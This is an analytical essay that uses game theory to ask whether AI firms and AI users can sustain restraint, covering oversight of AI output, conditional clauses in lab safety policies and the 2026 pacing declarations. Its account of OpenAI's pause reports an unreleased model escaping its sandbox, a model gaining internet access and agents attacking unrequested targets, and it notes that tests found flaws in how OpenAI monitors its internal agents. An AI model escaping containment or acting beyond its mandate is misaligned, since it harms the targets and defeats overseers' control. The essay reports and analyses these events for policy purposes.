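Innovation often comes with growth, which helps restraint, but it can also eliminate the business that the firms are protecting. Ivaldi and colleagues model this as a chance that one firm's invention drives the other out. In their survey, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels failed most often because of entry by outsiders and disputes over how to adjust the agreement. New technology makes both more likely.

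The cartel in methionine, a feed additive, faced competition from Monsanto, which had entered the market with a new liquid version and refused to join. The cartel soon had little effect on prices, and one member, Rhône-Poulenc, reported it to the authorities in return for leniency. Rhône-Poulenc did not report a second cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market. In vitamin B6, Chinese producers raised their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel decided to disband in 1994.

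Most of the 81 cartels sold intermediate goods such as chemicals, steel and paper, which change slowly, so their average life of eight years is a poor guide to how long AI companies could maintain restraint. An outsider who found a cheaper method could undermine an agreement among the current leaders in AI. Fast innovation does not rule out collusion, however, since the makers of computer memory chips also formed a cartel.

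### AI companies that depend on investors

An AI company that spends more than it earns would fail the test that Levenstein and Suslow applied to cartel members, because it has no income to cover interest. But that alone doesn't shorten its horizon. A chemical producer that can't pay its interest is usually in trouble, while a young company may lose money for years because its investors have chosen to pay for growth. Its survival depends on whether investors fund its next round. If they will fund only the company with the best model, no threat from a rival can make it slow down, just as with the insurer that has to find $4 million this quarter. If they will also fund a company that is slightly behind, restraint is still possible.

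The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 could weaken restraint or strengthen it. It makes money harder to raise, which lowers the chance of survival for companies that need it. Investors may also now expect lower profits or demand higher returns, and according to *Cyclical Markups*, either change makes colluding firms less concerned about future punishment. Companies that thought they were in a growing market may now think they are just past a peak. However, lower expectations also reduce the reward for leading, and therefore the temptation to race. Restraint weakens if companies lower their forecasts for later years more than for the next year or two.

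A planned stock market listing can create an endgame for some owners. Founders and early investors who intend to sell their shares soon after the listing gain from anything that raises the share price before they sell. If the listing is two quarters away and rivals need four quarters to notice a defection, the new shareholders will bear the punishment. Delaying the listing lengthens the sellers' horizon, but the company then has to raise private money for longer.

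### Parents, rescues and managers

Many AI developers are less fragile than this suggests. Some belong to large, profitable companies that can cover their losses for years, and others might expect a government or a buyer to save them. Such support gives a developer more reason to protect its future profits, but it also makes punishment for abandoning restraint less severe. Suppose the troubled insurer has a 50% chance of surviving the year, which is too low for restraint to be profitable when the lag is four quarters. If a guaranteed rescue raises this to 100%, restraint becomes profitable again, provided that the owners would get no more than about $2.76 million a quarter after a price war. Only a very generous rescue would do more harm than good. A takeover is more dangerous if the buyer pays for capability, because a developer then gains by being further ahead when the offer comes.

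A wealthy parent may also gain the most from a rival's failure. In the predation example, the healthy insurer started a war because it was patient and its competitor was weak. A market with one secure AI developer and one short of money could therefore be less stable than a market where both have moderate resources, even if the secure developer's horizon is very long.

Managers may weigh the future differently from owners, because bankruptcy can ruin a manager's reputation, while the owners lose only what they invested. At debt payments of $2.5 million a quarter, the owners needed a discount factor of 0.8 to prefer restraint. A manager who shared their profits but also counted bankruptcy as a loss of $3 million, equal to one quarter's profit under restraint, would need only 0.5. But if rivals take a year to respond, a manager who expects to leave sooner won't be there when the punishment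 starts. Deferring part of that manager's pay for several years and tying it to later profits would give the manager a reason to care about what happens after leaving.

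## Companies that use AI: many rivals who cannot see each other's oversight

Most companies that have to choose how much to delegate to AI buy it rather than develop it, and then decide how much of its work their staff should check. According to the ONS, the UK's statistics office, the share of British businesses with ten or more employees that use at least one AI technology rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. Dozens of such companies may compete in a single market, and none can see how much of the AI's work the others check.

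In *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's* (Dunham, 2026), Anna Tavis, who teaches human capital management at New York University, called the employers' position "pretty much a prisoner's dilemma". She argued in September 2026 that no employer wants to freeze its use of AI alone, and that doing so is "basically surrender" because only a government can regulate everyone at the same time. Tavis was talking about halting deployment altogether, a much bigger sacrifice than paying people to check a system's output. Her description also treats the choice as a single round, in which rivals cannot respond.

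### How much companies check

Survey estimates of how much humans review AI's work vary widely. In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, which questioned businesses in early 2025, 67% of 700 AI users reported significant human input or checking and only 2% reported none. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields. Only 36% said that people approve most AI actions beforehand, 26% said that people review selected decisions afterwards, 11% said that people step in only after an alert, and 20% didn't know.

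Large companies seem to delegate more. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenues above $500 million. For each of five kinds of AI, between 54% and 59% said their teams' systems could act without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. Forty-five percent believed their staff used AI output without checking it. To stay competitive, 87% wanted faster authorization of AI projects, and 91% of that group also wanted approval and control to work better.

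The surveys asked different people different questions, so these figures don't show that review fell from 67% to 36% in a year. Most of the British businesses used AI to generate text, and only 7% used agents, which act on their own. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a draft will usually read it, but approving each action of an agent is extra work. Few of the British businesses had a set procedure for checking, and most left it to whoever had used the tool.

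There is little evidence that companies are steadily reducing their review of AI work. As early as July 2024, McKinsey's *The state of AI* found that 27% of respondents whose companies used generative AI said staff reviewed all of its output, while a similar share said staff reviewed a fifth of it or less. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a recent move towards more review. Among companies with autonomous agents, the share that let automated tests alone approve some changes to live systems, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered the survey.

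A company that distrusts its AI system will check it out of self-interest, even without any threat from rivals. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the 92 respondents whose companies had profited most from AI were more likely than others to have decided when AI output needs a human check. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some checking pays for itself. The dilemma concerns checking beyond what pays for itself, where the company bears the whole cost but others get much of the benefit.

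### The delegation-verification dilemma

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, offers a theory of how individual habits could add up to such a dilemma. It describes five strategies for working with AI, listed here from the most scrutiny to the least:

- Reflective augmentation means looking for objections to the AI's output and accepting a conclusion only after working through the reasons for it.
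- Collaborative synthesis means refining the output together with the AI over many turns.
- Supervisory verification means letting the AI do the work and auditing it before use.
- Selective offloading means choosing among the other strategies according to what an error would cost.
- Instrumental delegation means accepting the output by default, unless an error is obvious.

People switch strategies as they learn how far to trust the system, how often they notice errors and how much effort checking takes. Hila expects people who want to understand the work to delegate where it seems safe and check when the stakes are high. Cautious users settle on selective audits. Those who mainly want volume gradually turn to instrumental delegation, partly because errors are harder to notice in fluent output.

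Hila models two users' choice between responsible and delegative use as a prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoff ordering (T > R > P > S) but no numerical values. For a whole population, Hila describes three possible equilibria. In "delegation lock-in", people who would rather check their work stop doing so because they are at a disadvantage against the faster majority. In "stratified assurance", a lasting minority keeps checking. In "high-integrity provenance", institutions change the payoffs by imposing audits and disclosure rules.

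Hila adapts the account of lock-in from the economist Brian Arthur, who showed how an inferior technology can persist because so many people already use it. The payoff from delegating when n people do so is:

U = P(n)/C + r × n

Here P is the quality of the results (not the punishment payoff), C is the effort needed to get them, and r is the advantage of working the same way as one more person. Quality may improve at first, but beyond some level of adoption it falls because errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the results. Even then, each new user makes delegation more attractive as long as r exceeds the resulting fall in P/C, so more people can keep starting to delegate while the results get worse.

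Hila's argument is about what could happen, and it includes no data on whether quality or judgement has declined. The model also describes individual users instead of firms and has no discount factor, so it can't show when repeated dealings would prevent lock-in. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists how delegation evolves among the open questions in its field and proposes experiments with repeated interaction to study it.

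Hila is more hopeful about disclosure in small groups, where each member prefers to be open about using AI if the others are. That seems right for a team with a common goal, but a firm that has stopped checking its AI's work has a strong reason to hide this from its competitors.

### From two firms to ten

Ten recruitment agencies, in an invented example, use AI to draw up shortlists of job applicants. Each quarter, an agency can pay its staff to check the shortlists, at a cost of c = 1. Checking prevents the scandals and lawsuits that would turn clients against the whole trade. One agency's checking is worth V = 1.5 to all the agencies together, and they share this benefit equally. With n agencies, the payoffs are:

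- R = V − c = 0.5 for each agency when all of them check.
- P = 0 for each when none of them does.
- T = (n − 1)V/n for an agency that stops while the others continue, or 1.35 with ten agencies.
- S = V/n − c for an agency that checks alone, or −0.85 with ten agencies.

An agency that stops checking saves 1 and loses its 0.15 share of the benefit, so it gains 0.85 whatever the others do. In a single round, Tavis's word "surrender" fairly describes being the only agency that checks.

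If the agencies meet every quarter and all stop for good once anyone is seen to stop, the usual threshold, (T − R)/(T − P), becomes:

δ ≥ (nc − V)/((n − 1)V)

The minimum discount factor that sustains cooperation is 0.33 for two agencies, 0.63 for ten and 0.66 for a hundred. It never exceeds c/V, which is 0.67, however many agencies there are, because an agency can never gain more than c by lapsing and always stands to lose V − c in every later quarter. The two insurers' effective discount factor of 0.923 is therefore high enough to sustain cooperation in a market of any size.

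Price agreements are harder to sustain in a large group because the temptation to undercut grows with the number of rivals, whereas an agency that stops checking only saves a fixed cost. If it could also answer clients faster and win business from its rivals, the number of rivals would matter here too. For example, if it took business worth 0.1 from each rival, the threshold discount factor for ten agencies would rise to 0.78, and at a discount factor of 0.923 restraint would fail with more than 51 agencies.

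### When a lapse may go unnoticed

All this assumes that the other agencies notice a lapse at once. Let q be the probability that they notice it in any one quarter, after which they all stop checking for good. An agency that lapses for a quarter gains T − R immediately. With probability q, it loses R in every quarter from the next one on. Restraint is at least as good when:

q × δR/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R

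Solving for q, with ten agencies and δ = 0.923, gives:

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δR) = (0.077 × 0.85)/(0.923 × 0.5) = 0.14

The other agencies must therefore have at least about a 14% chance each quarter of noticing a lapse, or 46% over a year. With two agencies, the quarterly minimum would be only 4%, and it would never exceed about 17%, however many agencies there were. If a lapse also won business worth 0.1 from each rival, the minimum for ten agencies would be 29%.

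A 14% chance of detection each quarter is low enough that a lapse could go on for seven quarters, on average, before anyone noticed. The nine rivals could provide that 14% together if each had an independent chance of less than 2% of catching the offender and could prove the lapse to the rest. But each would prefer to leave the investigating to the others.

Even 14% may be optimistic for something as private as human review. In ISACA's poll, a fifth of the people whose work includes auditing and securing such systems didn't know how their own organisation oversaw AI decisions, and a competitor would usually know less than they do. Only 18% said their employer required staff to disclose substantial use of AI and enforced the rule.

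A company can also keep a formal review step after people have stopped really checking the AI's work, as with insurance reviewers who rely on AI-written summaries. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by a technology executive, describes the same problem for a recruiter who approves candidates from a list that an AI system has already filtered and ranked. An outside inspector who looked only for a human signature would not notice that the real checking had stopped.

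False alarms become more common as the number of firms grows. Suppose each of the ten agencies checks faithfully but has a 1% chance each quarter of looking as if it doesn't. The chance that at least one of them triggers a false alarm in a given quarter is then almost 10%, so cooperation lasts only about ten quarters on average. Because that makes future cooperation worth less, the chance of noticing a real lapse has to rise from 14% to about 34%. Lapses are harder to detect if outsiders can see only the trade's overall error rate. One agency's lapse affects about a tenth of the shortlists, which is easy to mistake for bad luck, and nobody could tell which agency was responsible.

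### Punishing everyone for one firm's lapse

The agencies may not want to carry out their threat. If one stops checking and the other nine continue, each of the nine still earns 0.35 per quarter. If they stop as well, everyone earns nothing. The nine, who have done nothing wrong, would give up 3.15 between them to take 1.35 away from the offender.

The other companies might reasonably tolerate one free rider, but each one they tolerate leaves them with less to protect, which makes the next lapse harder to deter.

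| Agencies still checking | Each one's profit per quarter | Chance of noticing a further lapse that deterrence requires |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 14% |
| 9 | 0.35 | 20% |
| 8 | 0.20 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.05 | Fails even at 100% |

The group can carry two free riders if it can detect other lapses well enough, but it can't carry three.

Punishing only the offender avoids much of this. The agencies could set up a certification scheme, so that clients give credit for checking only to its members, and expel any agency that lapses. An expelled agency would earn nothing, as it does when everyone stops checking, so the required chance of detection would still be 14%. But the others could keep checking, and a false alarm would harm only the accused agency. With a 1% rate of false alarms, the required chance of detection would be about 17% instead of 34%. The scheme works only if clients care about the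 certificate and the certifier can tell real review from a mere signature.

Some firms have little to fear from either kind of punishment. When there are many competitors, one firm's failure doesn't end the game for the others, so each firm mainly needs to consider its own chance of survival. An agency with an 80% chance of lasting another quarter has an effective discount factor of about 0.78. To deter it, the others would need a 49% chance of noticing its lapse. If its chance of survival is below about 65%, even certain detection won't deter it.

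New entrants pose a similar problem. An agency built around AI from the start may never have employed reviewers, and if a scandal ruins it, the owners can start again under another name. Restraint by the established agencies also attracts such entrants, because it keeps clients' trust high for every agency. An entrant that replaces one of the ten and never checks anything earns 1.35 a quarter, while each agency that still checks its work earns 0.35. Three such entrants would be enough to end restraint among the other seven.

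It isn't clear that short-lived firms delegate most. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, younger firms were more likely to use AI. But Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenues above $1 billion were deploying AI agents at scale, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller ones stayed at 22%. If large companies are also the most likely to survive, many of the heaviest users of agents have long horizons. Their main obstacle to restraint would then be that they can't see one another's oversight.

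### When nobody is left who can review

The agencies' threat also assumes that they could start checking again. As with the insurers, that may be impossible once experienced reviewers have left, and Hila's argument implies that those who stay may lose the skill.

Surveys suggest that most companies have not yet cut many jobs because of AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's employment over the past three years, and on average they expected it to cut employment by only 0.7% over the next three. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 14% of respondents at organisations using AI said it had reduced their workforce in the past year, though 32% had expected this a year earlier. Now 39% expect a reduction in the coming year.

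However, headcount is a poor measure of skill. A reviewer who spends every day approving an AI system's work keeps the job but may slowly lose the ability to do that work alone. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a rational worker who decides how much to delegate and how carefully to verify the output. In this model, arbitrarily small differences in the ability to verify can lead to sharply different behaviour, with some workers delegating too much and reducing their oversight. The model compares workers instead of following one over time, but it suggests that a worker who gradually loses skill could suddenly stop doing any real checking.

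Weaker reviewers would also reduce the benefit of restraint. If the agencies' checking still cost 1 but caught fewer mistakes, so that V fell from 1.5 to 1.2, the required chance of noticing a lapse would rise from 14% to 37%. At V = 1, the agencies would gain nothing from restraint.

Grim trigger, the threat to stop checking for good, is more credible if agencies lose their reviewers altogether. After a collapse, no agency gains by checking alone, but all ten would gain by agreeing to start again. Each would earn 0.5 a quarter, worth about 6.5 today. An agency that expects its rivals to agree to this quickly has little reason to fear the punishment. But if rebuilding a review team costs each agency more than 6.5, or six and a half times the quarterly cost of checking, even restarting together isn't worthwhile, which makes the threat believable.

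Forgiveness becomes impractical well before the cost reaches 6.5. An agency could announce that it had rebuilt its team, save the money and profit from the others' checking until they noticed. Even if discovery would end cooperation permanently, an agency will rebuild honestly only if:

R/(1 − δ) − rebuilding cost ≥ T/(1 − δ(1 − q))

The left-hand side is the value of returning to restraint, and the right-hand side is the value of only pretending to return. The table gives the highest rebuilding cost that meets this condition. It also gives the shortest temporary punishment that would deter an initial lapse if the rebuilding cost were zero.

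| Chance of noticing a lapse, per quarter | Shortest punishment that deters | Highest rebuilding cost for an honest return |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 quarters | 5.1 |
| 50% | 5 quarters | 4.0 |
| 25% | 11 quarters | 2.1 |
| About 14% | Permanent | 0 |

The two columns show that when lapses are harder to notice, the punishment has to last longer and the agencies can afford to spend less on rebuilding afterwards. Rebuilding is also harder after a longer punishment. Reviewers who have been gone for two quarters might well come back, but after eleven quarters, most would have found other work, and nobody would have trained their successors. The cost of rebuilding would itself help deter lapses, so the punishment could be somewhat shorter, but agencies that had done nothing wrong would bear that cost after every false alarm.

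A loss of skill at only a few agencies can prevent a return. If three of the ten can't rebuild their teams, the other seven are in the situation shown in the last row of the earlier table, where restraint fails even with perfect detection. A single false alarm could therefore end human review throughout the trade if the punishment that follows lasts long enough for three agencies to lose their reviewers.

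Companies sometimes reverse such cuts. Tavis pointed to Meta, which had begun rehiring managers after earlier layoffs. Rehiring is easier while experienced people are still looking for work and remember how to do the job without AI. A firm could also keep a small team of reviewers in practice throughout a punishment, at some cost, so that it could expand the team later. That would make forgiveness possible, but it would also weaken the threat, because rivals would have less reason to believe that a collapse would be permanent.

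## AI companies' promises to hold back if rivals do

The leading AI developers have published safety policies that describe the safeguards they will have in place before they train or release a dangerous model. Some clauses make those safeguards depend on what other developers do. In 2026 the heads of several companies also publicly endorsed a slower pace of development. For these companies, the most important kind of delegation is handing AI research to AI, which affects their speed as well as their oversight.

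### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into tracked categories and requires safeguards once a model reaches a level called High or Critical. If another developer reaches one of these levels without comparable safeguards, a clause on marginal risk lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in that category. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information supporting its claim to be more protective.

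This clause is a weak version of tit for tat. OpenAI may respond to a defection but doesn't have to, and if it does, it must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause probably deters very little, because weaker safeguards at OpenAI mostly endanger the public rather than the rival. It does protect OpenAI from falling behind, which was also the main effect of reciprocity in the AI race game. Two companies with the same clause couldn't push each other's safeguards down, since each would have to keep its own stronger than the other's. However, if a single developer without such a clause had weak safeguards, all the others would then be allowed to lower theirs to nearly the same level.

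OpenAI makes all of these judgements itself. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee can overrule the decision. The clause sets out how OpenAI can lower its safeguards but has no rule for raising them again if the rival improves.

AI self-improvement is one of the tracked categories. A model reaches the Critical level if it can do AI research without people, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI must then halt development until it has worked out adequate safeguards. But the marginal risk clause covers every tracked category, so a rival that recklessly automated its research could release OpenAI from that halt. The argument from marginal risk seems weaker for self-improvement than for the other categories. An attacker who can already get help with a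 biological weapon from one model gains little from a second, but a second company that automates its research adds another chance of losing control and gives the first a reason to go faster.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has become more conditional. The first version, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, with an exception only for extreme emergencies. By October 2024, a footnote let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures, or was about to. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Letting a company lower its safeguards because it expects a rival to do so is dangerous, because two companies that each expected this of the other could both lower theirs.

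The February 2026 revision dropped the general promise to pause alone. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it commits Anthropic to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Anthropic would still delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A rival could end the delay by catching up, which gives the rival a reason to hurry. If two developers under the same rule each thought they were level, neither would have to delay.

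The reason for this condition seems to be that a leader can wait without losing first place. But in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a firm earns more the further ahead it is, so a leader on the safety line waits only if its lead is small. If the model is right about the incentives, Anthropic has promised restraint in the situation where it would give up the most by waiting. That would make the promise more valuable if Anthropic kept it, but harder for rivals to believe.

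### From Davos to September

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told an interviewer that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said on a panel with Hassabis that the obstacle was that geopolitical rivals were building the same technology. If the US stopped selling them advanced chips, he said, the matter would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could settle it.

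Taken literally, both men's statements describe a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each would prefer to hold back if the others did. But a company that planned to race while its rivals waited would also have good reason to say this.

By June, Amodei wanted binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that outside testers examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks, including automated AI research that could worsen the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

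The following month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

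The statement committed no company to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Without it, several companies might privately want to slow down but still race because each assumes the others don't want to. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

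In August, OpenAI slowed its AI training unilaterally. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's own explanation, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, mentions an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. It also mentions early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

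Less than four weeks later, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because customers were using Astra so heavily, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui also relayed a Bloomberg report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked with staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs.

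The next day, September 12, four rivals publicly agreed within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. US Eastern time. About an hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI business, formerly xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the companies needed to pace the frontier, and Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the essay pointed in the right direction, though the details needed work.

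### Amodei's plan and the lead over China

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models. This is the step that Anthropic took alone.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
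- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with due attention to how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so. It doesn't mean halting training. He believed an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

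He also argued that the democratic companies, acting alone, can't slow down by more than their lead over Chinese developers without falling behind. The most time they can gain by slowing down equals that lead, however sharply they slow. For example, suppose the Chinese developers are behind by nine months of full-speed progress and don't slow down. If the US companies cut their speed in half, the gap shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 18 months. By then the US companies have made nine months' worth of progress, so slowing down has gained them nine months. If they cut their speed by only a tenth, the gap takes 90 months to close, but they still gain only nine.

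A nine-month lead would therefore not provide the year or two that Amodei wanted. The delay would be longer if Chinese developers progressed more slowly than US companies can. At three quarters of the US companies' full speed, they would take 36 months to close the same gap with US companies running at half speed, and the delay would be 18 months. This may be partly why Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips.

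The limit also gives pacing an expected end, after which no US company could reward another for holding back or punish it for speeding up. In the 18-month example, companies that observed each other every quarter would be playing a six-round game. Nobody can measure the lead exactly, so the end would be uncertain, which undermines restraint less than a known end would. But each company might still want to speed up just before it expected the others to.

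That evening David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to limit the pace of frontier AI development without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules governing it for its own benefit.

Sacks's challenge is a poor test of sincerity. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down still loses by slowing down alone, so it might fail the test along with a cynical one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes the companies as seeing their situation this way. Connor Martin, a Council expert, thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take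 advantage.

President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists his resistance as an obstacle, along with competition and the pursuit of profit. His opposition mattered most for Amodei's second step, because Amodei thought some of the most useful ways for companies to coordinate would need government support.

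### What the companies did next

The table lists the main events from the declarations to the end of the year.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| September 12 | Four company heads endorse a slower pace | Words |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Act by one company |
| September 29 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Joint promise about audits and controls |
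| October 12 | Meta introduces its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Release |
| October 15 | Anthropic announces that evaluators have employee-like access | Act by one company |
| November | New models from Anthropic and OpenAI are in use | Release |
| By December 1 | OpenAI proposes shared limits on capability | Words |
| December 31 | Deadline for the six companies to hire outside auditors | Joint promise, not yet due |

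No company in these events slowed down in return for another's restraint. OpenAI's pause comes closest, since it began eight days after Altman's endorsement. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the cause was an internal incident in which a research model had gained limited access to the internet. When training resumed, OpenAI no longer allowed live internet access during frontier training. OpenAI seems to have been checking a system it had stopped trusting, which it might have done even without rivals.

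However, the company said the pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In the reputation theory of the laboratory games, a player who acts against their own interest can persuade rivals that they are the cooperative type, but the act is less persuasive if they also had a selfish reason for it. The pause also lasted only 11 days, which gave rivals little time to pause in response.

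AI companies jointly signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but it covers how they control their models rather than how fast they improve them. (The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence".) Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page accord, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu summarized its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as companies accepting responsibility.

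Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On December 3, the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they have to choose their auditors before those standards are settled. The accord could still help pace AI development later if the same auditors could also verify that companies were keeping a promise about speed.

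Two months after four rivals endorsed a slower pace, the market looked no different, but the model releases don't prove that any of them broke a promise. A company can release a model in November that it trained before September, and Amodei's definition of pacing allows training to continue. Some releases also make AI cheaper without advancing the frontier. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which it tested in November, matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

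### What evaluators can tell a rival

Anthropic's use of independent evaluators is the most developed attempt so far to make restraint observable. The company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it wanted evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. Amodei had already conceded that Anthropic's own long reports were not enough because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as Ball quoted him in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026).

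METR published the first big result of this access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team had worked at Anthropic since August 12, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

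Handing research to AI has therefore already changed the pace of progress, though people still do the most important parts. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the core of model training by itself, but researchers reported "signs of life" to METR. This does not show that Anthropic broke its September promise, because METR says the faster progress began in October 2025.

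A rival would learn some useful things from the assessment fairly quickly. It came out 12 weeks, or about one quarter, after the work began, whereas the insurers could tolerate a lag of eight quarters with constant stakes. But the estimate is too imprecise to check an agreement on speed. METR's central figure for the acceleration on Anthropic's own capability index is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If the companies had agreed to cut their pace by 25%, Anthropic's figure should fall from 1.9 to about 1.4, and both numbers are well within the range of 1.1 to 2.9.

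More precise evidence exists, but rivals can't see it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. That is a reasonable concern for a company that wants the industry to slow down, since details of a faster training method would speed everyone up. As a result, the best evidence of a company's pace may be what the company has the strongest reason to hide.

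METR had also planned to verify how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Rivals would have found this check especially useful, since in Gan's model the share of computing power that a lab gives to capabilities research determines how fast it races. A company could publish that share without revealing any of its methods.

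In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic, which could revoke any power METR had. The later assessment gives some support to each objection. METR's effort amounted to about two and a half full-time people, and one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

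However, an evaluator can support cooperation between rivals without having authority, because it only needs to inform them and they do the punishing. METR had secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Rivals can therefore learn how much they aren't seeing even from a heavily redacted report, and they could treat a sudden increase in redactions as a warning.

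Access elsewhere seems to have been narrower. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. METR lists a three-week exercise, published in October, in which one of its employees and one from the research group Redwood Research tested how well OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, which is valuable for safety, but the exercise covered OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July and was not designed to measure the company's pace.

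### No agreed pace to defend

Grim trigger and tit for tat both require players to recognise a defection. The September declarations contained no number, date or baseline, and Berkowitz doubted at the time whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant. Because nobody has defined the pace, a company can't defect from it, and rivals that sped up themselves would find it hard to say they were punishing anyone.

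If the companies did agree on a pace, the threat to race would be easy to believe, because they are already racing. But it would be hard to use that threat against only the company that broke the agreement. If Google sped up and Anthropic sped up in response, OpenAI would face more danger even though it had kept its word, much like the nine recruitment agencies that suffered when everyone stopped checking. The written clauses don't solve this problem. They let a company lower its safeguards or end a delay, and neither response is designed to hurt the company that defected.

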